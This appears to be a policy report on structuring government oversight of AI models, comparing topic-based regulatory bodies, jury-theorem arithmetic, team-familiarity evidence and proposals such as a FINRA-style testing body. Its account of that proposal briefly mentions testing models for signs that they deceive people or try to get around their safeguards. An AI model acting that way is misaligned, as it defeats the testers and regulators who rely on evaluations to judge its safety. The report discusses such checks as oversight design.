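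Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord in late September, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The original text had no penalties or timeline. On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed deadlines for four of its main goals, and the companies must hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards organisation (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

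The deadlines make the accord more serious, though it is still not binding. They also show that the task force is mainly meant to deal with the few companies that develop the most capable models. Its remit lists several groups to consult, including consumers, religious organisations and "critical infrastructure providers", a term that covers banks and hospitals, but the list does not include the regulators of banks and hospitals.

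In November, on the day the task force met, Treasury Secretary Bessent disclosed that Chinese AI models had powered a cyberattack on refrigeration systems and a blood bank in France, according to Emergent. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the government set up after Mythos, so he would naturally hear about such an attack, but a health official would be better placed to say what a blood bank can do when its refrigerators fail.

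### The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Three British regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 because online companies raised questions that fell to more than one of them. They were the Competition and Markets Authority; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, joined in 2021. The forum has a small staff but no legal powers. It can help its members agree, but each still decides its own cases.

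No member is responsible for health or national security. Finance is only partly covered, because the Bank of England, which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, is not a member. The medicines regulator and the AI Security Institute are not members either.

The forum is stronger than this suggests, because some members regulate a subject across industries. The data protection regulator can examine both a bank's assistant and a hospital's note-taker, since both use personal data. The competition authority can look at the developer behind both products, and in 2023 it reviewed the market for general-purpose models. Either could notice that the two products share a model, which the bank's supervisor and the hospital's might not. But they would be looking for breaches of privacy or competition law. The data protection regulator could notice a wrong drug dose, because personal data has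 to be accurate, but someone else would have to judge the danger to the patient.

The forum has published work on how algorithms can cause harm and how to audit them, and in 2025 it asked for views on AI agents. Its most practical AI project was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that began in April 2024. A company with a new product could send in a question and get one informal answer from all the relevant members, instead of approaching each separately. The answer did not bind the regulators, and the forum published anonymous summaries so other companies could learn from them.

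To use the hub, a company needed a question within the remit of at least two of the four members. A firm building a mortgage assistant would qualify, because its product involves both financial conduct and personal data. A firm building a hospital note-taker might have an equally difficult question about personal data and medical device law, but it would not qualify, because only personal data falls within a member's remit. The rule was reasonable for a pilot with limited staff, but it meant that the forum was least able to help with questions that involved both a member and an outside authority.

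The forum's members invite other regulators to discussions and work with them on particular projects. These guests can contribute what they know, and their lack of a vote matters little because the forum cannot make binding decisions. But they do not help choose the forum's programme, and the members decide when a guest would be useful. A health regulator would therefore be wise to ask to take part before an issue that affects it comes up.

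### The US Digital Health Advisory Committee

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2023 it set up the Digital Health Advisory Committee to advise it on technologies such as AI. The committee has nine core voting members. When a meeting needs expertise that they lack, the FDA can add temporary voting members from its other advisory committees or its consultants. Their votes count the same as the core members' votes at that meeting.

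The committee's first two meetings were both about generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to a request. This kind of AI is hard for a device regulator to assess because it can give different answers to the same question, and because the company that sells the device often builds it on another company's model, which may change after the FDA has examined the product. When the committee first met, in November 2024, the FDA had authorised close to a thousand devices that used AI but none that used generative AI. Over two days, members discussed what evidence a manufacturer should provide before selling such a device and how to monitor it in use.

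The second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with generative AI for mental health. The FDA asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression and that talks to the patient like a therapist. The FDA then asked what would change if people could get the chatbot without a prescription, if it made the diagnosis itself, or if the patient was a child. Members could say when the risks became harder to accept, and they spent much of the discussion on how the chatbot would recognise and respond to a patient at risk of suicide.

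The committee keeps its nine core members and changes only its advisers, which suits this kind of question. A specialist in children's mental health can say much more about the chatbot than about software that reads X-rays, so a permanent seat would often waste that person's time. The core members can compare what they hear with what they heard the year before. The FDA decides which devices companies can sell and does not have to follow the committee's advice, so a badly chosen panel would do limited harm.

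The main weakness is that the FDA chooses the temporary members, writes the questions and receives the answers. An agency that wanted a particular answer could pick people likely to give it. Public meetings make that harder because anyone can see who took part and what they said, unlike at the National Security Council or CFIUS.

The committee is also of limited use for a risk that crosses sectors, because it covers medical devices. It can advise on how a general-purpose model behaves inside a device, but the FDA does not regulate the model itself, and a bank's problems with the same model are outside the committee's scope. Many note-takers that only draft records for a doctor to check do not count as medical devices in the United States either, so the committee might never hear about the hospital or the bank in the example.

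### The four bodies compared

Each of these bodies has a fixed core and varies who else takes part through sub-groups, guests or temporary votes. They differ more in what they can do about a problem than in how their membership works. None gives a sector regulator the right that the US Agriculture Department has on CFIUS, which is to join any case that involves its field and have a say in whether a case does. A bank or hospital regulator can attend the main meeting only if it already holds a seat or is invited.

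| | European AI Board | US Super Intelligence Force | UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | US Digital Health Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | One representative per member state | Seven named officials, led by the Director of National Intelligence | Regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct | Nine voting members |
| What varies | Sub-groups, substitutes and guests | Topics, which the leaders divide among themselves, and some of the people who attend | Guests and partners on projects | Temporary voting members at each meeting |
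| Who chooses | Each state names its own people, and the Board invites guests | The President chose the leaders | The four regulators | The FDA |
| Powers | Advises, while the AI Office and national authorities enforce | None of its own, though members can use the powers of their offices | None of its own, though each member can enforce its own laws | Advises the FDA |
| Sectors missing | No sector has its own seat, and health and finance depend on national representatives and sub-groups | Health, and the regulators that supervise banks | Health, security and the supervisor of bank safety | Everything outside health |

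## Does changing the members by topic lead to better decisions?

No one appears to have directly tested whether a regulatory body makes better decisions when its members change with the topic. A mathematical argument supports bringing in different experts for different questions, but most of the evidence on changing membership in software teams, flight crews and courts supports keeping the same people together.

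### Three votes or nine

The argument starts from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If every member is equally likely to be right, and right more than half the time, and their votes are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer.

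Regulators aren't equally good at every topic. If they were, a large body with a fixed membership would be best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), adding weaker members lowers a group's average ability but also makes it easier for the majority to overrule any one member's mistake. The group's decisions can therefore get better or worse.

In a hypothetical body of nine members, three each come from finance, health and security. Each member is right 80% of the time in their own field and 55% of the time outside it. On a finance question, all three finance members are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

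If all nine members vote, the majority is right only 80.6% of the time, because the six outsiders outnumber the three finance experts and can outvote them. When all three experts are right, the outsiders outvote them about 7% of the time. When only two are right, those two are outvoted about a quarter of the time.

But a body that changes its members has to send each question to the right ones. Three outsiders answer a finance question correctly only 57.5% of the time, so misrouting a question lowers accuracy by 32.1 percentage points compared with routing it correctly. Correct routing raises accuracy by 9.0 points over a vote of all nine members, so the smaller group loses its advantage once the body misroutes about 28% of its questions (9.0 ÷ 32.1). That leaves a comfortable margin for questions with an obvious label, such as a bank's request to use a new mortgage assistant. It leaves less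 for a fault in a general-purpose model, which may first appear in a sector that has little to do with the cause.

The ranking of line-ups changes when a question belongs to two fields. Suppose a model has misread both loan papers and patients' notes, and the body's answer counts as right only if it judges both parts correctly. The table shows each line-up's chance of doing so, along with the earlier results.

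| Question | Who votes | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | The three finance members | 89.6% |
| Finance | All nine members | 80.6% |
| Finance, misrouted | Three outsiders | 57.5% |
| Half finance, half health | The three finance members | 51.5% |
| Half finance, half health | All nine members | 65.0% |
| Half finance, half health | Finance and health members, all six voting on both halves | 65.6% |
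| Half finance, half health | Finance and health members, each group deciding its own half | 80.3% |

The finance configuration does worst because its members are good at the finance half and nearly guessing on the health half. A joint configuration does best, but only if the finance members decide the finance half and the health members decide the health half. If all six vote on both halves, with a coin toss to settle ties, they do hardly better than the full body. So the body needs both kinds of expert, and it also has to split the question and let each kind decide the part they know.

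Theorists call it a premise-based procedure when a group votes on each component of a question and works out the conclusion from the results, instead of voting on the conclusion directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which method works better depends on whether members are good at judging the components or the conclusion. For a faulty model, members can probably judge the components (whether it misread the loan papers and whether it misread the notes) more easily than whether the model as a whole is safe.

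### Too many overlaps to list

A designer might try to list every combination of two or more sectors in advance. With n sectors, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these. The formula takes all 2ⁿ possible combinations and subtracts the one with no sectors and the n with only one. Finance, health and security have four such combinations, made up of the three pairs and all three together. Five sectors have 26, and the 16 sectors of US critical infrastructure have 65,519.

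Most of those will never come up, so a short list of the most likely ones might be enough for three sectors. For more sectors, a general rule works better. The body could have one configuration per sector and require the configuration for every affected sector to take part. Sixteen configurations and one rule would then cover all 65,519 overlaps. But someone would still have to work out which sectors a question affects. If they overlook health in the two-part question, the finance members will answer it alone and be right about half the time.

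### How much depends on the assumptions

The percentages are invented, and the small group's advantage depends heavily on how little the outsiders know. If the outsiders were right 60% of the time on finance questions, the full body would be right 86.0% of the time. If they were right about 64% of the time, the full body would do as well as the three experts, and at 65% it would do slightly better, reaching the right answer 90.4% of the time.

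Whether a security official is closer to 55% or 65% probably depends on the question. Few security officials would have a useful opinion on how a bank should check that a borrower can repay, but most could judge whether a developer tested its model properly before release. Changing the members therefore makes more sense for questions about a particular use of a model than for questions about the model itself.

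Nobody knows these percentages for real officials either. Whoever designs the body has to rely on stand-ins such as job titles, which can mislead. For example, a hospital regulator who used to write software may understand a faulty model better than the official from the security agency.

Members also talk to one another before they vote, and outsiders often defer to experts. If the six outsiders all copied the finance members' majority, the full body would be right 89.6% of the time, the same as the finance members alone. If everyone instead followed one respected finance official, the body would be right 80% of the time, the same as that official.

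In theory, the best method is to weight each vote by the voter's reliability. The standard formula is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. An expert who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and an outsider who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. The six outsiders have a combined weight of 1.20, so they could never overturn the experts, even when the experts split two to one. In this example, no way of counting the outsiders' votes improves the decision. A fixed body whose members defer well can match one that changes its members, but it takes three times as many people's time.

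If 101 people are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 84% of the time. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) analyses committees whose members can hand their votes to experts. In a large committee, it is best if only a limited number do so, because members who delegate no longer contribute what they know. This matters little for an oversight body of nine or twelve, but it is a reason to consult widely when many hospitals or banks have used the same model.

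Independence is the least realistic assumption, because voters usually share evidence, training and ways of thinking, and so tend to be wrong together. If the three members from each field always agreed with one another, right or wrong, the finance configuration would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single finance official, and the full body would fall to 69.9%. The smaller group would still be more accurate than the full body.

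Errors are worse when all the members share them. If all nine rely on the same misleading documents from the developer, the body is likely to decide wrongly whichever of them attend. An independent test of the model would help, unlike new attendance rules.

The calculation also treats ability as fixed, although people usually judge a question better when they have more time to study it. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, consider a committee with a fixed salary budget, which can pay many members for a little time each or a few members for longer. The best size depends partly on how quickly the members learn. This favours small configurations for technical questions, where an extra week of reading can noticeably improve a member's judgement. Members of large groups may also feel less responsible and put in less effort.

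Finally, some questions have no right answer of the kind the theorem needs. Suppose a tool saves a hospital's doctors an hour a day but causes some wrong doses. How many wrong doses the hospital should tolerate is partly a judgement about what matters. A health official belongs in that discussion, even if nine engineers could predict the number of wrong doses more accurately, because the official is responsible for patients.

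### What happens when a team changes

The calculation adds up votes as if the members were strangers, but members of a real body learn who knows what, whom to trust and how to disagree, and they lose some of that knowledge when the group changes.

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, used records from an Indian software services firm to study whether teams perform better when their members have worked together before. They measured familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together. More familiar teams performed significantly better. Years at the firm did not consistently predict how well a team did, though years in a particular role did.

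Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, studied 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro. A 50% increase in team familiarity was associated with 19% fewer software defects and 30% smaller deviations from the budget.

The study is large and the measure is sensible, but managers may have kept successful teams together, in which case success would partly explain familiarity. The setting is also very different from regulation. A software team works together every day and can count its defects, while a regulator may not learn for years that it made a mistake. Huckman and Staats note that much of the research covers fairly routine work, such as surgery and auditing, and that in some settings people who stay together too long become stale.

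*Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (Huckman and Staats, 2009), a later study at the same firm, is more useful for deciding whom to appoint. It looked at projects whose requirements changed along the way. Teams handled these changes better when individual members had varied experience, and worse when the variety came from combining different specialists. Familiarity among members helped mixed teams in some cases. An AI oversight body will constantly face unexpected problems, so this is an argument for choosing core members who have each worked in more than one field. Someone who has regulated both banks and medical devices might be more useful than two people who have each regulated one.

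*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, another study of software projects at a large Indian firm, found that working together in the same place improved later performance significantly more than working together at a distance. That is discouraging for officials who mostly meet by video. It also means that a body that meets four times a year loses little familiarity when its members change.

The evidence on flight crews is more striking but much more limited. US accident investigators examined 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which they had found the crew at least partly responsible. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which they had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day together. Schedules at two airlines implied that about 7% of crews at one and 30% at the other would be on their first day together at any time, which would predict between one and five such accidents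 out of 15. In seven of 16 accidents (44%), the crew was on its first flight together, compared with an expected 3% to 11%.

Huckman and Staats give the first figure as 73% of commercial aviation incidents, which sounds firmer than 11 out of 15. The investigators also took their comparison schedules from 1993, after the accidents. But a 1986 NASA experiment had a similar result. Crews flew the same scenario in a simulator, and those who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors.

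Pilots have seconds to notice a mistake and point it out, whereas regulators usually have weeks, so flight crews are a poor guide to an oversight body's ordinary meetings. They are a reasonable guide to an emergency, when officials who have never met might have a few hours to decide whether to switch off a model that hospitals use. Officials who had practised together would be less likely to make mistakes.

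### Judges who get new colleagues

Evidence from courts is most relevant here, because judges, like regulators, are officials who apply the law in small groups and often have to decide whether to intervene. At Germany's Constitutional Court, chambers of three judges handle most complaints from people who believe the state has violated their rights. The court regularly changes who sits in each chamber, mainly because judges leave after 12 years, so no judge can stop a change or choose when it happens.

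Engel (2021, *Lucky You*) found 135 points at which a judge's familiarity with the rest of the chamber dropped sharply, some of which affected two or three judges at once. The main test compared the ten decisions before each drop with the ten after it. On several measures, complainants succeeded less often after the drop.

The court upholds only about 2% of complaints, so rejection is the normal outcome and the easiest to defend. Engel's explanation is that judges who know each other work faster, which leaves time for difficult cases, and trust each other enough to rule against the government. In *Does Group Familiarity Improve Deliberations in Judicial Teams?*, Swalve (2022) examined 21,613 criminal appeals at another German court, the Federal Court of Justice, where cases were assigned to groups of judges almost at random. Groups whose judges knew each other better were substantially more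 likely to hold a hearing and wrote longer justifications.

The two studies suggest that judges who are familiar with each other put in more effort, and that a newly formed group tends to choose whatever takes the least work and courage. For an AI regulator, that would usually mean leaving a product on the market. Neither study shows that judges who are familiar with each other are right more often.

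These findings count against some ways of changing the members more than others. An oversight body's finance configuration can have the same members every time, so they can get to know each other as well as the members of a fixed body. The Council of the EU's farm officials became so close that they bypassed the committee meant to coordinate them. A new panel for each case would lose most of this familiarity, and a joint configuration would bring together two groups who know their own colleagues but not each other. The calculated gain is also largest for joint configurations, so their potential members should meet beforehand, perhaps in a yearly exercise built around an invented fault.

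### When anyone can attend

A body's membership can also change unintentionally. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, used the term "fluid participation" for organisations in which people's involvement varies over time, so that the decision makers for any kind of choice "change capriciously". Their main example was universities. They compared each decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

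They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten participants, ten decisions and 20 problems. In each period, every participant and every problem went to whichever available decision looked closest to completion. The simulation covered 324 situations, with different workloads and different rules about which decisions each participant and problem could go to. On average, the simulated organisation made nine of its ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. It made many decisions before any problem had reached them, or after the problems had moved on to another decision.

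When each problem could go to only one decision, 58% of decisions solved a problem, compared with 26% when any problem could go to any decision. But under the stricter rule, problems waited longer for a suitable meeting and decisions usually took longer. Limiting which participants could join which decision also tended to lengthen decisions.

In one combination, any problem could go to any decision but each decision had its own specialist, and the organisation made nearly every decision while solving almost no problems. The equivalent in an AI oversight body would be expert configurations with no firm rule about which one takes which question. A report about a faulty model could move from the finance agenda to the security agenda and then to the health agenda, and each configuration could finish its meeting on time because the report had gone elsewhere.

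These numbers come from a simplified model inspired by universities, so they are little guide to how often real regulators fail. A variable-composition body also differs from the model in the most important respect, because it has rules about who attends. But officials can ignore those rules or lack the staff to follow them, and attendance would then become more capricious.

### What it costs, and the usual remedies

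Forum shopping is the most obvious drawback. With the invented percentages, a developer that wants the body to get a finance question wrong can raise the chance of a wrong decision from 10.4% to 42.5% by getting the question sent to three outsiders. Choosing a meeting for convenience can look just as bad, as the Dutch government found when it put software patents on a fisheries agenda.

The usual remedy is to prevent anyone with an interest in the result from choosing who decides. At the German Constitutional Court, each judge has a fixed set of subjects, and new judges mostly inherit the subjects of those they replace. Judges keep their cases even when they change chambers, so nobody can move a case to a different judge by reassigning judges. A developer could still mislabel its problem, so the oversight body would also need to let other regulators claim a role in the case.

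Changing the members also gives power to whoever decides which topics exist, who attends for each and whether to meet at all. The FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to an advisory committee, but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The FDA may have had good reasons, but a committee that rarely meets has little influence, however well its members are chosen.

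A chair can also sway the group once it meets. In *Primus Inter Pares?*, Swalve analyzed more than 21,000 decisions by the Federal Court of Justice's criminal panels and found that chief judges appear to be almost twice as influential as the other judges, although every judge has the same vote. Bodies usually limit a chair's power by letting a set number of members call a meeting, rotating the chair and publishing who attended. An AI body could also publish its reasons for each routing decision. Letting more people call meetings will lead to more meetings, some of them unnecessary.

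A committee can lose its memory of past reviews when temporary members outnumber regular ones. When an FDA committee reviewed a gene therapy from the company Sarepta, only four of the 14 voting members were regular members, because scheduling conflicts kept many others away, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel For Sarepta’s Gene Therapy Heavy On Temporary Voting Members*. But three of the temporary members had taken part in earlier reviews of drugs for muscular dystrophy, so they may have remembered more about that disease than the regular members did. Citeline's *US FDA Looks To Assure Advisory Committees' Subject Expertise With More Temporary Members* reports that the FDA's drug centre has considered relying more on temporary voters so that their expertise fits the issue.

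Inviting the same guests back is an easy remedy. Others are a permanent staff who keep the files, and core members with overlapping terms. The German court typically puts one long-serving judge in a chamber with one or two newer ones. However, guests may defer to a strong core. Engel cites research on American appeals courts in which judges who joined a panel temporarily were more willing to go along with the permanent judges' views. Guests invited for knowledge the others lack are of little use if they defer, so an AI body could ask them for a written opinion before the meeting.

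Responsibility can also become unclear. The finance configuration may deal with the loan papers and the health configuration with the patients' notes, while neither takes responsibility for the model that made errors in both. The usual remedy is to name one authority that keeps the case until it closes, like the lead agencies in American investment screening. A lead authority may see the whole case through its own field, so the others need a right to object. A simpler option is to let panels only advise, as the FDA does. At the German court, a chamber of three can decide only if it is unanimous, and otherwise the case goes to the full Senate of eight judges. A body with several configurations needs a similar place to send disagreements, or a joint configuration could stay deadlocked while hospitals and banks keep using the model.

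The difficulty of sharing confidential information is the hardest drawback of changing membership to reduce, because the obstacles are often legal. A bank supervisor may not be allowed to share what it learns from a bank, a health authority has to protect patients' records, and a security agency may hold information that most officials are not cleared to see. A body with changing members has to settle these questions again whenever someone new attends, while a fixed body can settle them once.

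Pairs of authorities often sign agreements on what information they may share, but 16 authorities would need 120 such agreements to cover every pair. A single agreement that all of them sign in advance is more practical, and the crisis groups for the largest banks already work this way. If a statute forbids sharing, only a legislature can change it.

A body can also reduce what it needs to share. To find out whether a bank and a hospital have the same problem, their regulators need only the name and version of the underlying model, the kind of error and the date, not loan files or medical records. A secretariat could collect these facts from every sector, look for matches and invite the regulators concerned. Somebody would have to require banks and hospitals to record which model their products use, which many may not know.

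## What are the alternatives, and how would each handle the same case?

The main alternatives to a body whose members change by topic are a single AI regulator, the existing sector regulators, an industry-run body under government supervision, and a permanent council with fixed members. Politicians and companies in the United States promoted versions of all four in 2026, so most of the examples here are American.

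### A single AI regulator

Supporters of a single regulator argue that if thousands of products contain the same model, one authority with its own engineers can examine it once, and every sector can use the result. Sunstein's commission is one version of this. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office that could block a model's release, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

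Thune has been negotiating a bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. In mid-September the senators had not published a text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

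Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that a single regulator would not be independent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and an AI regulator would too. A president could use it to favour one developer or punish another. Gadinis prefers a private board that writes safety standards, with independent auditors to check that developers follow them.

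The model for this is accounting. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The board that succeeded it became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC, the US securities regulator, refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto who sits on the board, but has had no other power over it.

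This is a serious objection to a new agency, but it applies almost equally to the existing ones, since the President can dismiss most of their heads too. Under the Senate draft, a developer that suspected a political motive could at least go to court. The accounting board also needed governments. The SEC forced it to become independent, and companies follow its standards because more than 140 jurisdictions require them to. An AI standards board would also need some authority willing to stop a developer that failed its audit.

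A single body could also be badly designed and hard to replace. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed this risk for international institutions. They thought a central body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and make forum shopping harder. But it would be slow to set up, could be brittle, and would have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many do. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation.

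The dilemma about strictness is milder within one country, because a legislature can require every developer to take part. But the legislature could still lock in a poor design. A regulator that Congress built around catastrophic risks in 2026 might have no staff who understand hospitals, and Congress could take years to change that.

### The existing sector regulators

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, the White House said Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that Congress instead leave AI to existing regulators and create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI applications under relaxed rules. The reasoning is that the United States leads in AI by removing barriers, and that people who already regulate medicines or banks are best placed to judge AI in those fields.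 The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework is not binding and creates no new duties for agencies.

A sector regulator usually has power over a product's users or sellers but not over the developer of the model inside it. The White House framework partly addresses this by asking Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, and that they plan for the concerns those models raise. That would help with a model that can break into banks, but it would do little about one that recommends the wrong dose, a danger unrelated to national security.

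States could not easily fill the gap either. Under the framework, they could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, but they could not regulate how companies develop AI or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

A better defense of this approach is that regulators can reach a developer through its customers, as the EU's financial authorities can with cloud companies. But each regulator would apply pressure for its own reasons, their demands might conflict, and most American regulators outside finance lack this power.

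Events have also weakened the case for a hands-off approach. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that US officials privately admit it is untenable, because fears about cyberattacks forced them to improvise twice in the summer of 2026. They restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models first, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### An industry-run body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the SEC supervises it. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is the fullest statement of the idea by someone who would have to follow such a body's rules.

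The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt, but a foreign or openly downloadable model that met the benchmarks would be covered. Developers would let the body examine each frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Its testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually keep some secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

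Hassabis argues that this body could keep up with the technology, which an ordinary agency might not. Testing advanced models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and industry can pay for both. The idea quickly attracted support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella as a backer and quotes friendly remarks from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought the idea better than direct government regulation.

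The Trump administration was already working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By September, Gadinis described a Treasury plan in which the body would report to a Treasury official instead.

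Critics think that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay for it, and they have evidence from FINRA. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises people who sue brokers, but the absence of any labels is still hard to explain away.

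Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the idea to credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would still go ahead, but would split the funding so that only neutral funders pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and industry pays for shared testing equipment.

Hassabis himself proposes a board with a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA's public governors must already outnumber those from the industry, a rule regulators imposed after a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold the majority. The outlet is small and the SEC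 would have to agree, but if the report is right, even a rule that followed a scandal may last only about 30 years.

Other critics accept the body but would limit its job. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give it a narrow role alongside public oversight. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing.

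Nguyen and colleagues also point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every advanced model would become a prime target for spies. They expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Hassabis leaves room for "other high-risk domains", but his list of tests begins with cyberattacks and biological threats, so it may be a long time before the tests cover hospital doses.

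### A permanent council with fixed members

Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the closest current proposal to a permanent council. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, the US standards institute, within 90 days of becoming law. The bill fixes how the board's members are chosen, and NIST's director would select at least one of them. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

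The general argument for fixed membership is that members get to know one another and hear every subject, and that no developer can steer a question towards a friendlier group. The previous section's evidence on software teams and courts mostly supports this. The main objection is that members with equal standing may discuss a problem without anyone taking charge of it, as happened on the US biodefence committee.

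*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three ways to govern a network of organisations and when each is suitable. Members can govern jointly, which suits a small group whose members trust one another, agree on goals and need few skills beyond their own. One member can lead, which suits a somewhat larger group that agrees less. Members can also set up a separate organisation to run the network, which suits a large group whose members broadly agree and need shared skills that none of them has. Provan and Kenis did not test these propositions in the paper.

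Regulators of banks, hospitals and security don't fit neatly into any of the three. They pursue different goals, which favours a lead agency, but they all need expert testing of models, which favours a separate organisation. A council of equals is joint governance, which looks like the worst fit. Giving the council a strong staff and a chair with real authority would help, but the council would then begin to look like a single regulator with an advisory board.

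### One model, two problems

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. On day 1, its testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in software that banks and shops use for card payments. A company with early access has also put the model in a product that suggests drug doses to hospital staff. On day 5, a hospital pharmacist notices several dangerously high suggestions, stops them before any patient is hurt, and tells the company. The cause, which nobody knows yet, is that the model sometimes takes a figure from the wrong row of a table, in this case a table of kidney test results.

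The dose problem would be reported the same way under all four alternatives, so the table follows the payment flaws, except where the doses affect the answer. Assuming the product counts as a medical device, its maker normally has 30 days under FDA rules to report a fault that could seriously injure someone if it happened again. If the maker takes all 30, the report arrives on day 35, five days after the release.

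| | Single AI regulator | Sector regulators | Industry-run body | Permanent council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first, after the developer? | The regulator, if the law requires developers to report | The Treasury's clearinghouse, if the developer chooses to report | The body, if the developer submits the model | The NSA, by day 9, under Warner's bill |
| Who convenes whom? | The regulator calls in the developer and consults the Treasury | The Treasury calls the banks, while the FDA deals with the maker of the hospital product | The body meets the developer and the security agencies | The chair calls the members |
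| Who can order a delay? | The regulator, subject to the courts | Nobody has clear power over the model, though the FDA can act against the hospital product | Nobody at first, and later the body by failing the model | The council, but only if Congress gives it that power |
| What is likely to be missed? | The unsafe doses | The common cause of faults in different fields | The unsafe doses | Problems in fields without a seat |
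| Who answers for the result? | The head of the regulator | Each agency for its own field, and nobody for the model | The body's board, to its federal supervisor | All the members together |

The single regulator does best on payments. It has the engineers to check the finding and the power to hold the model back, and if it decides badly, Congress knows whom to question. It is weaker on the hospital, because an agency whose job is to prevent catastrophes has little reason to ask how a model reads kidney tests, and the pharmacist has no reason to write to it. It would probably approve the release on day 30, after the developer dealt with the payment problem, and learn about the dosing problem afterwards.

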